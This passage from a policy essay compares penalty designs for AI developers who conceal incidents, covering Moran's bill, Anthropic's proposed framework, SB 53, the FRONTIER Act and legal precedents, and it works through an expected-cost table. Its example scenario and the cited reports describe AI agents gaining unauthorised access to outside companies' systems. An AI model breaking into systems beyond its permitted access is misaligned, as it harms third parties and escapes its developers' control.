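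So Moran's bill fixes the protection but leaves the penalty for silence to the Secretary's judgment. The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, counting each day as a separate offence, after weighing its culpability, good faith, past violations and other factors. A year of concealment could cost as much as $730 million, but there is no minimum. A developer deciding whether to hide an incident would have to guess its fine, and an optimistic one might guess very low.

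### What Anthropic has proposed

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended civil penalties for developers that fail to report incidents, publish a safety framework or carry out required evaluations. The penalties would grow with a company's global revenue and repeated violations, but the document specifies no percentages or minimum. Developers would have 15 days to report incidents, and their reports would be exempt from public-records laws. Anthropic did not ask for the protection Moran's bill offers against prosecutors using a report, and it said complying with a federal regime should not shield a company from liability under state law.

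The framework also lists safeguards against regulators who overreach. For example, a legislature could require the agency to go to court before imposing fines or other remedies on unsafe models, or allow it to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. A penalty floor also limits official discretion, but it guards against regulators who are too lenient.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the leaked draft bill as a translation of these ideas into legislative language that left some of them out. Public criticism of the draft has focused much more on who could block a dangerous model than on fines. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block one, and Hashim reports that the court would decide without deferring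 to the department or to independent evaluators.

Preemption is the part of the draft that matters most for reporting. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would override some state laws, including those on incident reporting. A federal law that did this would also remove California's penalty for concealment, so enforcement would depend on the penalty that replaced it. Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Cimino has since said that the preemption wording was not precise enough and that Anthropic would rewrite it.

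### Fines that grow with the company

Tying a fine to revenue keeps it from becoming trivial as a company grows, and lets a law set how the fine is calculated without setting the amount. European data-protection law, for example, caps fines for the worst breaches at 4% of worldwide turnover. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, a little over a quarter of the maximum, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. A percentage cap still leaves the regulator a lot of judgment about the size of the fine.

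A fixed percentage would remove that judgment and keep the main drawback of a floor. Under a mandatory fine of 1% of revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million for filing a report two days late.

Revenue is also a poor measure of some AI developers' size, because a start-up can train a powerful model on investors' money before it has many customers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, counts a developer as large if over three years it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that qualified with $60 million in revenue would average $20 million a year, and 3% of that is $600,000, less than California's cap. Three percent of its average annual development spending would be at least $10 million. The €15 million alternative in the EU's cap deals with the same problem.

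### Making officials act, or explain why they won't

The law could set a minimum fine and let a regulator go below it only by publishing the reasons. The Tunney Act of 1974 has a similar rule for American antitrust settlements. The Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement with an explanation, take public comments for 60 days, and persuade a judge that the deal serves the public interest.

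An AI regulator with this power could excuse a small developer that withheld a file in good faith. The Internal Revenue Service could not excuse small-business owners before Congress rewrote section 6707A. Publishing the reasons for a reduced fine would also make leniency visible, which was the advantage Kydland and Prescott saw in simple rules. But judges have seldom rejected a settlement under the Tunney Act, and officials learn to write explanations that nobody can object to. The explanation for an AI fine might also depend on security details that the regulator can't publish.

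Another option is to leave the amount alone and require the regulator to decide by a deadline whether to bring a case. The Supreme Court considered a duty like this in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). Federal labour law required the Secretary of Labor to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue within 60 days if he found probable cause. The Court held that the losing candidate could ask a judge to review the Secretary's decision not to sue, and that the Secretary had to give written reasons. *Heckler*, the case that protects most decisions not to enforce from judicial review, treated that statute as an exception because it gave the Secretary clear instructions.

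A frontier AI law could require the attorney general to decide within 180 days of receiving a report or a credible complaint. But somebody would need the right to sue if officials ignored the deadline. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge the federal government's failure to make immigration arrests, although the statutes they relied on said officials "shall" make them. A company whose systems an AI agent had damaged would have a better claim to standing, but many incidents have no outside victim. Deadlines also don't provide staff, and the Environmental Protection Agency responded to its own 180-day deadline by listing fewer pollutants.

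The FRONTIER Act instead gives more people the power to sue. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, and could then seek penalties and court orders themselves. If each of ten attorneys general independently had a 10% chance of bringing a case, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%. The real figure would be lower, because they talk to one another and often wait to see who goes first, but ten enforcers are still harder to lobby than one.

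The bill limits this by stopping the states' cases if the federal attorney general sues over the same violations. The states' cases resume if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a case, agree to a small penalty in a binding judgment, and probably prevent the states from seeking more.

Leniency is also harder to promise when there are many enforcers, because each can use what the others learn. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that finds bias through monitoring required by one regulator creates evidence of breaches for several others. Uber needed a settlement with all fifty states. A leniency rule for AI would have to bind every enforcer, as Moran's restriction on using reports would.

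### One break-in under four schemes

An example makes the differences between these designs clearer. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue finds that one of its agents has entered another company's system. Such cases are no longer unusual. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May.

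The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each law requires the developer to report the break-in. SB 53 at present generally would not.
- The report would reveal that monitoring promised in the developer's safety framework had been switched off for 30 days.
- If the developer hides the break-in, there is a 10% chance that officials discover it a year after the deadline and collect every fine in full.
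- Lost customers, lawsuits and repairs cost $50 million if the break-in becomes known, whoever reveals it.
- The developer is neutral about risk and considers only money.

Under California's cap, the developer faces the maximum of $1 million for the framework breach and another $1 million for failing to report. The second scheme applies the $1 million daily minimum from S. 2938 to both violations, although the bill has no reporting duty. The third fixes a non-waivable penalty of $1 billion for each violation, about a week of this developer's revenue. The fourth fixes a $1 billion penalty only for knowing concealment. The framework breach carries a discretionary fine of up to $1 million, which the developer avoids by reporting.

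| Scheme | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's cap | $51 million | $5 million | 98% | Seek any sum up to $2 million, or none |
| S. 2938's floor | $80 million | $45 million | 18% | Decline to sue, or settle early; a judge can only go higher |
| Fixed $1 billion per violation | $1.05 billion | $205 million | 51% | Decline to sue; cannot lower either fine |
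| Fixed $1 billion for concealment, with leniency | $50 million | $105 million | 5% | Choose the fine for the breach; cannot lower the fine for concealment |

If the chance of discovery is 3%, hiding the break-in is cheaper for the developer than reporting it under all four schemes. At 10%, reporting is cheaper only under the concealment fine. At 25%, it is also cheaper under the Senate bill's floor, and at 60%, under the $1 billion fine for every violation. Under California's cap, reporting is cheaper only if discovery is almost certain, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face, and it may not be cheaper even then. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the state caps as limits on total liability for an incident, and on that reading hiding the break-in adds nothing to the fine.

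Based on fines alone, the threshold would be 50% under both SB 53's cap and the $1 billion fine, even though the latter is a thousand times larger. This is because each scheme sets the same fine for a breach as for staying silent about it.

The results also depend on the other assumptions. Under the Senate bill's floor, the threshold rises from 18% to 39% if the monitoring was off for 180 days instead of 30, because the report would expose a longer breach. Under the concealment fine, it rises from 5% to 17% if publicity would cost the developer $200 million instead of $50 million. If the government could prove knowledge in only half the cases it discovered, the expected cost of hiding would fall from $105 million to $55 million, barely more than the cost of reporting.

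### Whether leniency excuses carelessness

Supporters of heavy fines would object, with some justification, that the concealment scheme gives a developer much less reason to keep its monitoring on. A developer will choose the cheaper of its two options, so at a 10% chance of discovery the break-in costs it $205 million under the $1 billion fine for every violation, but only $50 million under the scheme with leniency. All of that $50 million comes from customers and lawsuits, and none from the law's own penalties.

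That advantage depends on officials collecting the $2 billion. If they thought the fine was absurd for a month of faulty monitoring and sued in only a quarter of the cases they discovered, the developer's expected cost would fall to $55 million. Most of the extra deterrence would disappear, and the government still wouldn't have received a report.

The law could also fine a company that reports a violation for the carelessness behind it. Kaplow and Shavell's model allows this as long as reporting stays cheaper than hiding. The fine could be up to about $55 million if the chance of discovery is 10%, but only about $2.5 million if it is 5%. A legislature that doesn't know the chance of discovery should probably be cautious. If it raised the maximum fine for the framework breach to $20 million and let a judge impose it even on a developer that reported, the chance of discovery above which reporting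 is cheaper than hiding would rise from 5% to about 6.5%. Repeat offenders could pay more, since a company that reports the same failure every few months is treating the discount for reporting as permission to keep failing.

Critics of official discretion have a different complaint, that companies will lobby over whatever remains flexible. Under the concealment scheme, a developer that hid a break-in couldn't ask for a smaller fine, so it would argue that nobody senior had known, or that its vague first notice counted as a report. It could also press the attorney general not to sue. These arguments are narrower than a request for leniency, and a judge can check the first two against messages and logs if the company was required to keep them. The decision not to sue is harder to control. Giving several officials the power to enforce, setting a deadline and publishing reasons would each help,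 but each would also add people who might see a report, giving a nervous company another reason not to file one.

Public pressure can also work against leniency. After a break-in that hurt people, an attorney general who had promised not to seek a fine would face demands to seek one. A statute could bar the fine, but a legislature could repeal that protection as quickly as Congress rewrote the tax-shelter penalty. A developer's lawyers would have to consider that risk when advising it whether to report.
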